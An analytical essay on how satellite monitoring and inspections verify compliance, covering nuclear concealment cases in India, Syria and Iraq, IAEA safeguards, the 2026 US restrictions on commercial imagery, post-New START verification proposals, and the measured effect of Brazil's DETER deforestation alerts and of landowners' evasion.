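In 1995 American satellites photographed preparations for a test at Pokhran, India's nuclear test site in the desert. American diplomats confronted Indian officials with the photographs, and no test followed. India also got a good idea from this of what the satellites could see. Three years later, crews at Pokhran did much of their work at night, moved heavy equipment back to its usual place before morning, and hid cables and freshly dug sand. They knew roughly when satellites would pass, so more images taken on the same schedule would have shown little more.

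The US government learned of India's nuclear tests of May 11, 1998, from India's public announcement. A review led by David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, partly blamed analysts' assumptions. The party that had just won India's election had openly promised to make India a nuclear power, but American officials expected it to be as cautious in office as earlier governments. Seismic stations recorded the May 11 explosions but not two much smaller ones that India announced on May 13.

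### Syria's disguised reactor

In the early 2000s Syria built a reactor near the Euphrates with North Korean help. It resembled a North Korean reactor that produces plutonium and has a recognizable shape from above. The Syrian builders enclosed theirs in extra walls and a flat roof to make it look like a plain square building. They piped in river water underground instead of building a cooling tower, which would have revealed the reactor. They also put it in a small valley and avoided obvious air defenses.

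American analysts had noticed the building before 2007 but could not tell what it was for. They became confident that it was a reactor after Israel obtained photographs taken from the ground and inside the building. Israel bombed the site in September 2007, and Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building. IAEA inspectors visited once, in 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. The agency did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor. Baker notes that no major diplomatic effort followed, because Syria was by then in civil war.

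In Iraq and Syria, having satellite images of a facility was not enough to identify it. Analysts recognize a facility by comparing it with ones they already know, so a builder can keep them from recognizing it by leaving out the familiar features.

### Iraq again, 2002 and 2003

After missing so much in 1991, American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake in October 2002, when they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Part of their evidence was satellite images of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Analysts took the trucks for decontamination vehicles, which would suggest that the depots held chemical weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell showed such images to the Security Council on February 5, 2003. Nine days later Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector for chemical and biological weapons, told the Council that the activity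 at one of the depots could just as easily have been routine.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons in hundreds of visits. The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003. The American-led team that searched the country afterward also found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991.

A presidential commission later found that some of the alarm came from a statistical error. Analysts believed activity at suspected chemical sites had increased, but American satellites had also started photographing those sites more often. If trucks visit a depot one day in ten, 20 images will show them about twice and 100 images about ten times, even though the depot is no busier.

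Private analysts have made similar mistakes with less at stake. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015) lists a suspected centrifuge plant in Syria that was a cotton mill, and a round concrete foundation in Iran that suggested a reactor but belonged to a hotel. A visit to either site would have quickly shown what it was.

### Access to undeclared sites

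The IAEA's standard agreements had a large gap because negotiators designed them to check declared facilities. Baker collects several explanations from experts. Negotiators around 1970 seem to have expected intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plant. They also thought that few countries could build one and that no government would let inspectors roam freely. Iraq's secret nuclear program disproved the first two assumptions, and the shock helped weaken the third.

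The agency first began to use powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples. Then in 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that each state can choose to accept. A state that accepts it must report on its uranium mines, the other buildings at its nuclear sites, and related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country. A government may say it cannot provide access, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way.

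Sampling works because handling uranium leaves microscopic particles behind. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory can tell whether the particles are natural or processed. The IAEA sampled three suspected sites in Iran and found processed uranium at all three, which Iran struggled to explain.

Someone still has to choose where inspectors take swipe samples. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set up its own satellite imagery unit in 2001, and it uses images to plan inspections, check what states have declared and look for changes between visits. But Baker concludes that the IAEA's leads on secret sites come mainly from national intelligence agencies, and that it could not replace them. Intelligence agencies also benefit, because a finding by international inspectors is more credible than an accusation from a rival government, especially since the 2003 Iraq war.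 Intelligence tips followed by inspections form a two-stage check that keeps false alarms manageable.

The Additional Protocol also allows sampling of air, water or soil across a whole region, a method that would depend less on tips. The IAEA has not used this power, and its board would have to approve its use. According to *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, a feasibility study found that a network of air samplers could be very expensive and that centrifuge plants would be the hardest to detect.

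### How good is the record?

Baker sorts nuclear agreements into three types and finds that, in each, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure, while weaker predecessors did fail. For example, standard IAEA safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, but no state is known to have built a secret plant for making nuclear material while the stronger Additional Protocol was in force there.

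This is encouraging, but it is based on very few attempts to cheat. For each strong system, the table gives the detection rate at which it would have a 5% chance of a perfect record across its known tests. The true rate could be lower, but a perfect record would then have been less likely.

| System | Known serious tests | Detected | Rate that gives this record 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
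| IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol | 1 (Iran) | 1 | 5% |
| INF Treaty, START I and New START | 1 (a Russian missile) | 1 | 5% |
| Global network for detecting nuclear tests | 6 (North Korea) | 6 | 61% |

We can learn almost nothing about a detection rate from one success in one attempt. The North Korean record is better evidence because it has more cases and because North Korea announced its tests, so outsiders would have known about a miss. A successful cheater would not appear in the other two rows of the table. Baker accepts this limit but doubts that many secrets remain, since governments usually want others to know that they have nuclear weapons, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. That argument is stronger for finished weapons than for programs abandoned halfway, which governments have much less reason to reveal.

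The Russian missile is also hard to count as a success for inspections, because the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty 26 years after the treaty took effect and 13 years after its inspections ended. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, and mostly credits satellites and other national technical means. The Additional Protocol also has a selection problem, because joining is voluntary and a government that plans to cheat can stay out. Syria had not joined when it built its reactor.

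Verification may work partly through deterrence, because governments that expect to be caught don't try to cheat. But a lack of attempts could also mean that few governments wanted to cheat. The failures are easier to interpret. Several governments hid facilities from a system that mostly checked declared ones, and the IAEA is still slow to check for undeclared activity. For 2021, it had not finished this evaluation for 60 of the 132 states with an Additional Protocol.

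### Commercial images and China's silos

For most of the Cold War, only a few governments had detailed satellite images. The first public images came from NASA's Landsat in 1972, with pixels 80 meters wide. A French satellite reduced the pixel width to 10 meters in 1986, and an American company reached one meter in 1999. Planet Labs now uses more than 200 satellites to photograph most of the world's land every day.

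In the summer of 2021, private researchers using commercial images found hundreds of new missile silos under construction in northern China. Silos are hard to hide while crews are digging them. An American Minuteman silo is about 24 meters deep and 7.6 meters wide, so digging one removes some 1,100 cubic meters of earth, and silo designs are similar enough across countries that analysts know what to look for. The political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg wrote in Good Authority that the US government had probably known about the silos for some time. It may have kept quiet to protect its sources or to avoid public pressure for a confrontation. After the researchers published, US Strategic Command all but confirmed the discovery.

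The main change commercial imagery made was that a government could discuss a suspected violation using pictures that were already public, without revealing what its own satellites could do, but could no longer decide alone whether the public would hear about it. The images of China's silos did not show how many would hold missiles. Some analysts thought China might want the silos seen, as part of a shell game in which an adversary has to treat every silo as loaded. No agreement limited the silos, so nobody could call them a violation.

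### The imagery restrictions of 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026. Before the attack, the Chinese company MizarVision had published images of American forces gathering in the Middle East, much as American companies had shown Russian forces gathering around Ukraine before Russia invaded in 2022. The Space Diplomacy Newsletter's *Militaries of the World, China Too Can See You Coming* concludes that great powers go ahead even when everyone can watch.

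American companies soon stopped supplying many images of the region. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that Planet, whose images journalists had been using to document strikes on US bases and on an Iranian school, began delaying new images by four days on March 6. On March 11 the company extended the delay to two weeks and expanded it to cover all of Iran, and on April 4 it made the delay indefinite. By then, the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images of the conflict area, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters.

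So the government restricted the supply of images by request. American law also lets it order licensed companies to withhold images for national security, a power known as "shutter control," but it has never formally used that power. A request can work nearly as well because the US government is these companies' biggest customer, the researcher Ollie Ballinger explains in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026). Another large company, Vantor, also limited access but told Columbia Journalism Review that it had received no explicit request.

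The stated reason was that Iran might use the images to target American and allied forces. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted that concern but thought a two-week delay would have addressed it. Lair suspected that embarrassment explained any restriction beyond that.

Washington also acted against foreign suppliers, imposing sanctions on three Chinese companies in May. In its *Fact Sheet*, the State Department accuses MizarVision of publishing images that detailed American military activity, and a second company, The Earth Eye, of supplying images to Iran. The third, Chang Guang, had collected images of US and allied bases to support Iranian requests, according to VOA, the US government broadcaster. The sanctions thus covered two quite different acts, publishing images and passing them to a country at war. They did not stop publication.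 Zhang (2026) reports in *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs* that Chang Guang released pictures of the two companies' headquarters in June, calling them "routine satellite news."

Journalists worked around part of the blackout. The Washington Post compared images Iran had released of damaged American bases with older Planet images and coarser ones from a public European satellite. It counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 US military sites, many more than officials had acknowledged. Its reporters told Columbia Journalism Review that recent Planet images would have made the count more precise and removed doubts about whether the Iranian pictures were genuine.

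In early July Planet restored access to images of nearly 800 places in Iran, according to InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of BBC reporting. But on November 30, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that images of the Middle East war were being held back at Washington's request.

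The 1972 ban on interfering with the other side's satellites did not stop a government from pressuring companies based in its own territory. An agreement that relied on commercial images would need a rule on such pressure, or suppliers in several countries, because the American restrictions covered places where the United States was one of the parties being observed.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile, as they could under START I, but New START no longer assigned a set number of warheads to each type of missile.

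The expiry ended the legal right to these inspections, but the visits had stopped years earlier. The two countries paused them early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) records none since 2021. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. In January 2025, the United States still judged "with high confidence" that Russia had not carried out any large-scale activity above the limits. Morić and Korda infer that remote monitoring could have detected a significant violation for at least two years after the last inspection. That is plausible for missile launchers, though there was apparently no large violation to detect, and analysts still had years of declared data and findings from earlier visits to draw on.

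In November 2025, three months before New START expired, Morić and Korda published a proposal for the United States and Russia to keep the treaty's limits, resume exchanging data, and replace inspectors with "cooperative technical means." Each government would actively show things to the other side's satellites, whereas the older arrangement only required it not to interfere with them.

To check whether a silo holds a missile, the inspecting side would choose the silo and a time window, and the host would open the door as a satellite passed. The same could be done with the missile hatches of a submarine in port. To let warheads be counted, the host would uncover the front section of a chosen missile and leave the reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads, in view. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry painted codes large enough for a satellite to identify each one. This extends the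 SALT II idea of making differences visible from above. A fin that now marks nuclear-capable B-52 bombers is only about 30 centimeters long, or one pixel in the best ordinary commercial image.

Between these displays, satellites would look for missiles being loaded. Loading one large Russian missile takes about 12 hours and needs cranes and heavy vehicles, which are visible at a resolution of 2.5 to 4.5 meters. Every gap between satellite passes would therefore have to be shorter than 12 hours. Simulations by Morić suggest that commercial fleets can pass over this often.

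Warhead storage sites are harder to monitor because trucks can come and go between satellite passes, so here the plan relies on comparing radar images from different days. Radar can detect very small changes in the ground, including tire tracks. The host could cover access roads with compacted sand or lay metal chains across them, and the next radar image would show whether a truck had disturbed the sand or shifted the chains. Concrete blocks in front of the bunkers would slow any removal and force the host to bring in heavy equipment.

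All this is a proposal, although real images illustrate several parts. In one, a commercial picture of a submarine with its hatches open, the bumps in the tubes could be missiles or protective seals. American spy satellites can resolve 10 centimeters or better, which might be enough to tell which. But a host country could also put an inflatable decoy in a silo. Satellites cannot tell a nuclear warhead from a dummy either, so counting a missile's reentry vehicles gives only an upper limit on its nuclear warheads. The system would probably also miss the movement of a few weapons, or a small undeclared store.

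Inspectors could miss violations too. After the United States announced a New START inspection, Russia had an hour before it had to lock down the base, which was often long enough to drive mobile launchers away. Morić and Korda argue that inspections rarely uncover violations directly, and that a refusal to cooperate is a better warning sign. But Russia refused inspections for years and, according to the American assessment they cite, committed no large-scale violations, which complicates their argument. If Russia refused to open a silo under the new system, the United States would have reason to worry but still wouldn't know what was inside.

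## Brazil's deforestation alerts and the fall in forest clearing, 1988 to 2012

Brazil could send its own inspectors to stop illegal clearing, whereas in the arms control cases a government that detected a violation usually had to persuade another government to stop. In the year to July 2004, ranchers, farmers and land grabbers cleared 27,772 square kilometers of the Brazilian Amazon, according to Agência Brasil (2015). That year the government began using satellite alerts to direct inspectors to new clearings. By 2012 annual clearing had fallen 84%, to 4,571 square kilometers, which ((o))eco's *Confirmado o menor desmatamento da história na Amazônia* reported as the lowest since measurement began in 1988. Economists have since tried to estimate how much of this fall the alerts and inspections caused.

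### A yearly map and a fast alarm

INPE, Brazil's space research institute, has mapped Amazon clearing once a year since 1988 in a program called PRODES. For most of that time it used images with pixels 20 to 30 meters wide, taken in the dry season, when clouds are fewest. A PRODES year therefore runs from August to July. The program counts only the complete loss of primary forest, so forest thinned by loggers does not count until its canopy is gone. INPE's *A taxa consolidada de desmatamento para os nove estados da Amazônia Legal* (2025) explains that INPE now maps clearings down to 1 hectare, but includes only those larger than 6.25 hectares in the official rate, to keep it comparable with earlier years.

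PRODES never reclassifies land it has marked as cleared, so if forest grows back and someone cuts it down again, the second clearing does not count. Clouds block the view of some land even in the dry season. Between 2000 and 2023, clouds and other obstructions hid an average of 277,000 square kilometers a year, an area larger than the United Kingdom. The official rate includes an estimate of clearing in these hidden areas.

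PRODES results take six to eight months to process, so they are of little use for guiding inspectors. INPE developed DETER to provide faster alerts. DETER started in 2004, remained experimental until mid-2005, and used daily images from NASA's MODIS instrument. Each 250-meter pixel covers 6.25 hectares, the same area as the smallest clearing PRODES records, so DETER was much better at finding large clearings than small ones.

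DETER's alerts depend on technicians, who compare images from two dates, exclude clouds and land that PRODES has already marked as cleared, and look for places that have recently lost forest cover. INPE then sends the coordinates to IBAMA, the federal environmental enforcement agency.

PRODES measures clearing separately from DETER, so researchers can count the violations that DETER missed, which nobody can do for secret reactors or missiles.

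### From an alert to a penalty

Suppose a rancher starts clearing 100 hectares of public forest in June. The finished clearing would cover about 16 DETER pixels, so technicians should be able to spot it if the sky is clear. In DETER's early years, INPE compiled alerts into maps every two weeks, so IBAMA might have waited that long to learn about the site. Since 2011, INPE has processed images every weekday.

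IBAMA then decides whether to send a team. It has 30 units in the Amazon forest, or one for every 140,000 square kilometers, an area slightly larger than Greece. Teams sometimes need helicopters and support from state police.

If the team finds illegal clearing and can identify who is responsible, it will almost certainly issue a fine. Ferreira's *Essays in Public Economics* (2022) puts the usual fine at about 1,000 euros per hectare, or 100,000 euros here. The team can also place an embargo on the land, which prohibits its economic use and makes farm credit harder to get. If the rancher's tractors are still there, the team can seize or destroy them. The rancher may also face civil or criminal charges.

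Speed mattered mainly because it let inspectors seize tractors. Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, explain that people rarely left expensive machinery at a finished clearing, so inspectors could take it only if they interrupted the work. A seizure cost the offender money immediately, while fines often went unpaid. Before DETER, IBAMA relied on its own intelligence and a telephone hotline, and its teams often arrived too late to impose the heavier penalties. Identifying the offender was also difficult where several people might claim the same land.

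Ferreira's data from 2011 to 2020 support this account, although the effect is modest. About 8% of deforestation fines came with a seizure of equipment. If IBAMA issued the fine in the same month as an alert, the chance of a seizure rose by 1.5 to 2 percentage points, or about a fifth, so even a fast response usually captured no equipment. Fines issued three months after an alert were less likely than usual to come with a seizure.

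Teams may also have reached sites more slowly than some descriptions suggest. Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues, an economist who has studied the program, says in a University of Toronto article by Baggott (2024) that an inspector can usually reach a site within a week or so. But Ferreira finds that an alert raises the chance of a fine by about one percentage point in the same month and about two points in each of the next two months. Some of this delay may come from paperwork after the visit.

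Inspectors had two advantages over arms control inspectors. First, nearly all clearing was illegal. Even private landowners, who could legally clear up to 20% of a property, needed a permit, and officials told Assunção and colleagues informally that over 90% of clearing broke the law. Any real clearing behind an alert was therefore almost certainly a violation. Second, most offenders wanted to use the land, usually for cattle, so they were likely to come back even if they had left before the inspectors arrived.

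### Other explanations for the decline

Several other changes could have reduced clearing in these years. Soybean prices fell after a peak in 2004, which made cleared land less valuable. The government created new protected areas. In 2006 the main soy traders agreed to stop buying soy grown on newly cleared Amazon land, an agreement known as the soy moratorium. In 2008 the government began requiring farmers in the Amazon to show that they were following environmental rules before getting subsidized credit.

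The credit rules came too late to explain much of the decline. Pesquisa FAPESP (2020) gives a PRODES figure of 12,911 square kilometers for 2008, so about 64% of the total decline had happened by July of that year. The timing also casts some doubt on DETER's role. In the state of Amazonas, clearing fell from 1,232 square kilometers in 2004 to 775 in 2005, when DETER was still experimental, according to government slides titled *Divulgação da estimativa da Taxa de Desmatamento por Corte Raso do PRODES* (2012).

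The soy moratorium's direct reach was limited because pasture occupied 63% of cleared Amazon land and crops only 6%. It may have had indirect effects, because ranchers can use money from selling old pasture to soy farmers to clear forest elsewhere. Protected areas are hard to evaluate because the government often created them where clearing was heavy. A simple comparison can therefore make protection look harmful, and in one check by Assunção and colleagues, more protected land was associated with more clearing.

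Burgess, Costa and Olken (2019) note in *The Brazilian Amazon's Double Reversal of Fortune* that deforestation followed radically different patterns in the Amazon, the Congo Basin and Southeast Asia. World crop prices should affect forests in all three regions, so the different patterns suggest that something specific to Brazil mattered, although the regions also produce different crops.

Climate Policy Initiative's *How Better Monitoring and Law Enforcement Saved 60,000 km2 of the Amazon* concludes that enforcement contained most of the clearing and that other policies helped slightly. Two of the three economists who wrote the cloud study described below worked at this organization, so its conclusion is not independent of that study. The case for enforcement depends mainly on how well the cloud study separates the effect of enforcement from other causes.

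### Using clouds to measure the effect of enforcement

IBAMA sends more inspectors to places with more clearing, and inspectors discourage clearing. A simple comparison of fines and clearing across municipalities therefore mixes two opposite effects. When Assunção and colleagues made this comparison, the effects seemed to cancel out, and the estimated effect of a fine was almost exactly zero.

They needed what economists call an instrument, something that changed the number of inspections but had no other connection to clearing, and they used cloud cover. DETER could not produce alerts for land under cloud, so a municipality would get fewer alerts in a cloudy year, and IBAMA would be less likely to send a team. If enforcement works, clearing there should be higher the following year.

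The data cover 521 Amazon municipalities from 2006 to 2016. Assunção and colleagues used the number of deforestation fines as a sign that inspectors had been there, since inspectors almost always issued one when they found a violation. This measure does not depend on whether offenders paid. The study compares each municipality with itself in other years and removes changes that affected the whole Amazon in the same year, which accounts for many rival explanations. The soy moratorium, for example, would bias the result only if its effects were stronger or weaker where the previous year had been cloudy.

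In the basic comparison, 10 percentage points more cloud cover went with 5.6% fewer fines. The slightly smaller sample used for the main estimate gives a larger drop, of about 0.97 fines, when the average municipality received 10.5 a year. The same increase in cloud cover raised the next year's clearing by about 4.9%. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of a single fine:

4.9% more clearing ÷ 0.97 fewer fines ≈ 5% per fine

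Each additional fine, and the inspection it represents, reduced the next year's clearing by about 5%. The published study estimates that increasing enforcement by half, or about five more fines in an average municipality, would reduce clearing by 25%.

That figure is quite uncertain, because the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 50%. Clouds also only just pass the usual test of instrument strength, with a value of 10.1 against a rule-of-thumb threshold of 10. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

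People still quote different numbers from earlier versions of the study. *DETERing Illegal Deforestation in the Amazon*, an early draft by Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, reported that clearing from 2007 to 2011 was 73% lower than it would have been without fines. In their working paper, Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2019) estimated that halving enforcement would raise clearing by 44%. That estimate uses an effect of about 7.4% per fine, which the published article also reports as an alternative to its preferred 5%.

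#### The assumption about weather

The method is valid only if clouds affect the next year's clearing solely by changing enforcement. Clouds could also affect clearing by bringing rain, which changes how well forest burns and crops grow. Assunção and colleagues therefore adjusted for rainfall and temperature, as well as crop and cattle prices and clouds in the PRODES images. The Amazon has few weather stations, so the rainfall data are imprecise, but a second set of weather data gave nearly the same result.

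The years before DETER provide a better test, because if clouds affected clearing through the weather, they should have done so then too. Using separate NASA cloud data, Assunção and colleagues found no such effect in 2003 or 2004, and an effect in the opposite direction in 2002. From 2006 onward, cloudier years were consistently followed by more clearing. Three years is a short comparison period, but the timing of the change fits the theory. Clearing also had no detectable relationship with later cloud cover, as one would expect if the result were not a coincidence.

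#### The test for displacement

Enforcement in one municipality would save less forest than it seemed to if ranchers moved next door. In the 2019 working paper, Assunção and colleagues tested for this by measuring clearing in surrounding municipalities, defined in turn as those that shared a border, the three nearest, and those within 100 kilometers. Under each definition, more enforcement in the central municipality was associated with less clearing around it. Ferreira studied much smaller areas, squares 15 kilometers wide, and found no clear change in clearing in the squares around one where a fine had been issued.

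Neither test would detect ranchers moving a long way, for example to Brazil's savanna or across the border into Bolivia. Within the Amazon, DETER gave offenders little reason to move because it covered the whole region. Offenders could see which areas were under cloud, but a clearing there would be visible once the clouds passed. A cloudy month could still delay the inspectors, perhaps long enough for offenders to get their tractors out.

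### How much the alerts added

The cloud study measures the combined effect of changes in alerts and inspections. Ferreira tried to measure the effect of the alerts alone. He argues that alerts can reduce deforestation only if they are informative, the enforcement agency uses them, and farmers respond to enforcement by clearing less. He estimated each of these with data from 2011 to 2020, so most of his evidence comes from after the big decline.

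The alerts were not very informative at first. In 2011 only about 10% of the area that PRODES recorded as cleared had received an alert in the same year, but by 2020 the share was over 40%. Accuracy improved too, and by 2019 about 70% of the area under alert had been cleared. Most of the rest was damaged forest that still had some of its trees.

The 10% figure raises the question of how DETER could have been so effective before 2011. Part of the answer may be that clearings were larger in the early years and so easier to find. People may also have overestimated how much the satellites could detect. Neither explanation can be tested with Ferreira's data for the years before 2011.

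To find out whether IBAMA used the alerts, Ferreira divided the Amazon into about 20,000 of the 15-kilometer squares. In a square with new clearing, the chance of at least one fine that year was 13%. It was much higher in squares that had received an alert:

| Squares with new clearing | Share of these squares | Chance of a fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No alert | 60% | 6% |
| Alert | 40% | 22% |

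The gap between 6% and 22% overstates the effect of the alerts because DETER was more likely to find large clearings, which IBAMA might have heard about anyway. Ferreira therefore compared the chance of a fine before and after each alert, and concluded that alerts accounted for about 7 of the 22 percentage points. Since 40% of the squares had alerts, this raised the overall chance of a fine by about 3 points. Alerts for mining and selective logging did not have the same effect on deforestation fines, which suggests that IBAMA was responding to the deforestation alerts. Alerts also saved money, since an inspection cost about 7,000 reais if it followed an alert and 16,000 if it didn't.

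For the third condition, Ferreira estimated that raising the chance of a fine by one percentage point saves about 150 square kilometers of forest a year. About 140 square kilometers are saved because people clear less when the risk is higher, and only 10 because people change their behavior after being punished. An increase of three points would therefore save about 450 square kilometers a year, or 6% of average yearly clearing in that decade.

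In the cloud study, Assunção and colleagues simulated clearing from 2007 to 2016 with fines held at their 2002 to 2004 average, before DETER. They estimated that people would have cleared 279,000 square kilometers, compared with the 69,500 they actually cleared. The difference is about 21,000 square kilometers a year, nearly 50 times Ferreira's estimate.

The two estimates cover different periods, but they differ mainly because they credit the alerts with different effects. Ferreira counts only the additional fines that followed from alerts, and assumes that IBAMA's other inspections would have gone ahead. The simulation attributes the whole increase in fines since 2004 to DETER, although the government was also changing how its agencies worked together and giving enforcement more priority. It also assumes that each fine has the same effect however many are issued. A companion simulation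 with no enforcement gives 338,000 square kilometers of clearing over the ten years. That is an average of 33,800 a year, compared with just over 29,000 in 1995, the worst year on record.

Ferreira's figure is probably the better guide to what the alerts added in the 2010s, once IBAMA had inspectors in the field. It may be too low for the first years, when the prospect of satellite surveillance was new and there was far more clearing to prevent. But the correction would have to be very large to raise the figure from 450 to 21,000.

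### Satellites and inspectors

In 2008 the federal government published a list of municipalities with especially heavy deforestation and targeted them for more intensive monitoring and enforcement. Assunção, McMillan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Environmental Targeting in the Amazon Rainforest*, estimate that this blacklist reduced deforestation by 43% in 2009 and 2010. They used a method called changes-in-changes to predict what would have happened in the listed municipalities without the policy. They based the prediction on how clearing changed in unlisted municipalities, allowing that change to differ between places with a lot of clearing and places with little.

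DETER covered the whole Amazon, including municipalities not on the list, so the 43% probably reflects how the government used the information more than any difference in the images. In the cloud study's data, being on the list was associated with almost nine more fines a year, nearly as many as the average municipality received in total. Clearing also fell in neighboring municipalities that were not on the list. Souza-Rodrigues, one of the economists who studied the blacklist, says in Baggott's article that the results depend on political will and on having people to send.

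The blacklist shows that more enforcement helped in areas that satellites already monitored, and Ferreira's work shows that alerts helped where inspectors were already working. Neither study can measure what satellites would have achieved without armed inspectors, because no part of the Amazon had DETER without IBAMA. The cloud study can't either, because municipalities under cloud lost some of their inspections as well as the alerts, and the study estimates the combined effect.

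The presence of inspectors may also have reduced homicides. Araujo, Possebom and Setti (2025), in *DETERring more than Deforestation*, applied the cloud method to homicides in the same 521 municipalities and years. They estimate that each additional deforestation fine reduced the homicide rate by 0.73 per 100,000 people, and that enforcement under DETER prevented about 1,477 homicides a year, a reduction of 15%. Their main measure also includes suicides and deaths of undetermined intent, because officials in the region often misclassify violent deaths, but they report similar results with other measures.

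This result uses the same data on clouds and fines as the cloud study and would share any flaw in the assumption about weather, so it does not independently confirm that study. The result is plausible, because people in the Amazon often fight over newly cleared land. Killings could have fallen because there was less such land to fight over, or because armed officers were nearby more often.

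## Evasion, unpaid fines and political reversal in Brazil, 2008 to 2026

In its early years, DETER missed clearings smaller than 25 hectares, or four of its pixels, so it could not direct inspectors to them. Landowners could learn this and clear smaller plots. They could also expect most fines to go unpaid. After 2018, the government punished fewer offenders, although the satellites kept working. Annual clearing nearly tripled between 2012 and 2021, then fell to a record low in 2026.

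### Clearings outside the count

PRODES used sharper images than DETER, but its official rate also had gaps. It left out regrown forest, patches under 6.25 hectares, and some drier and riverside forests that INPE did not classify as rainforest. The table shows how these rules would apply to someone who cleared 100 hectares in different ways.

| How the landowner clears 100 hectares | Early DETER alert | PRODES official rate |
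| --- | --- | --- |
| One block of old rainforest | Likely | Counted |
| Five separate blocks of 20 hectares | Unlikely | Counted |
| Twenty separate blocks of 5 hectares | Unlikely | Not counted |
| One block of regrown forest | Unlikely | Not counted |

Small plots can still enter the official rate later if they merge into a patch larger than 6.25 hectares. Splitting a clearing into scattered plots also makes the land harder to fence and to work with machinery. INPE later reduced DETER's gap by using images with 64-meter pixels, each covering about 0.4 hectares.

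Clearings became smaller. *Deforestation Scale and Farm Size* (Assunção, Gandour and colleagues, 2015) reports that in PRODES data, clearings under 25 hectares made up less than a quarter of the cleared area in 2002 and more than half in the early 2010s. Because the total was shrinking so fast, the area cleared in small plots could fall even as its share rose. If small clearings were 25% of the total in 2004 and 60% in 2012, their area would have fallen from about 6,900 to 2,700 square kilometers.

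The share could have risen because large landowners switched to smaller plots, or because they stopped clearing while small farmers carried on. To find out which, Assunção and colleagues matched clearings with the boundaries of about 71,000 registered properties in the states of Mato Grosso and Pará.

In Mato Grosso, large properties accounted for about 70% of the clearing on registered land throughout the period, even as the cleared plots got smaller. This suggests large landowners switched to clearing smaller plots. In Pará, the share from large properties fell from 60% to about 40%, while the share from small properties rose from 15% to about 40%. Small farmers there had little need to adapt, because in 2002 over 60% of their clearing was already in plots too small for DETER to detect.

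The evidence of deliberate evasion in Mato Grosso is indirect, and evasion can't have replaced much of the earlier clearing there, at least in plots large enough for PRODES to count. Between 2002 and 2012, clearing fell by more than 90% on registered properties of every size. But by 2012 less than a quarter of the clearing in either state was on registered land. Registration was voluntary, and people who planned to clear forest had a reason not to register, so the study may have missed many of the people most likely to evade.

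### When PRODES became a tool for punishment

In 2008 the government began matching PRODES maps with property records to identify the owners of newly cleared land, who could then face fines, embargoes or prison. Municipalities with high PRODES deforestation totals faced credit restrictions. Richards, Arima and colleagues (2016), in *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?*, proposed that landowners responded by clearing in places and ways that PRODES did not count.

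If so, PRODES should have agreed with other measures of forest loss before 2008 and diverged from them afterward. The main comparison was with Global Forest Change, a map of tree loss that the University of Maryland produces from 30-meter satellite images. From 2002 to 2008, PRODES recorded an average loss of about 19,000 square kilometers a year and the Maryland map about 20,000, a difference that could be chance. From 2009 to 2013, PRODES averaged about 5,000 and the Maryland map about 10,000, a statistically significant difference. The third dataset, NASA's count of fires, followed the Maryland map more closely than it followed PRODES. The fire count and the Maryland map both rose sharply in 2010 and 2012.

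The theory also predicts the widest gap where landowners knew the most about PRODES and had the most to gain from avoiding it. Richards and colleagues divided the region into squares 30 kilometers wide and found the largest gaps in northern Mato Grosso and northeastern Pará, where soybean and cattle businesses were raising demand for land. Many large landowners in these states had hired mapping experts to register their properties. Those experts would have known how INPE classified each piece of land, and so where a client could clear land without the clearing showing up in PRODES.

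The study used the change in the Maryland map after 2008 to estimate how much clearing PRODES would have recorded if nobody had been avoiding it. PRODES recorded about 9,000 square kilometers less than this over five years, or some 1,800 a year. The missing clearing also affected Brazil's climate accounts, which relied on PRODES. For 2009 to 2013, the PRODES data implied emissions of about 250 million metric tons of carbon, and the Maryland data more than 500 million.

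### Evasion or different definitions?

The two maps might have diverged even if no landowner had tried to avoid PRODES, because the Maryland map counts losses in small plots and regrown forest that PRODES does not. According to the study, the Maryland map recorded 5,000 to 6,000 square kilometers of loss a year in plots under 6.25 hectares, 2,500 on land that PRODES had already marked as cleared, and 500 in areas that PRODES treated as drier forest. These add up to at least 8,000 square kilometers a year, more than the gap between the maps after 2008.

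Uncounted clearing is therefore evidence of evasion only if it grew after 2008. The agreement between the maps before then seems to suggest that it did, but the close match in their overall totals was partly a coincidence. *Pervasive Rise of Small-scale Deforestation in Amazonia* (Kalamandeen, Gloor and colleagues, 2018) compared the maps only within the primary forest that PRODES monitors, which removes the differences over regrown and drier forest. There, the Maryland map showed about 34% less loss than PRODES in 2001 to 2003 and about 72% more in 2012 to 2014, so it was missing a lot of clearing in the early years. If it became better at finding small losses over time, that alone would have widened the gap between the maps.

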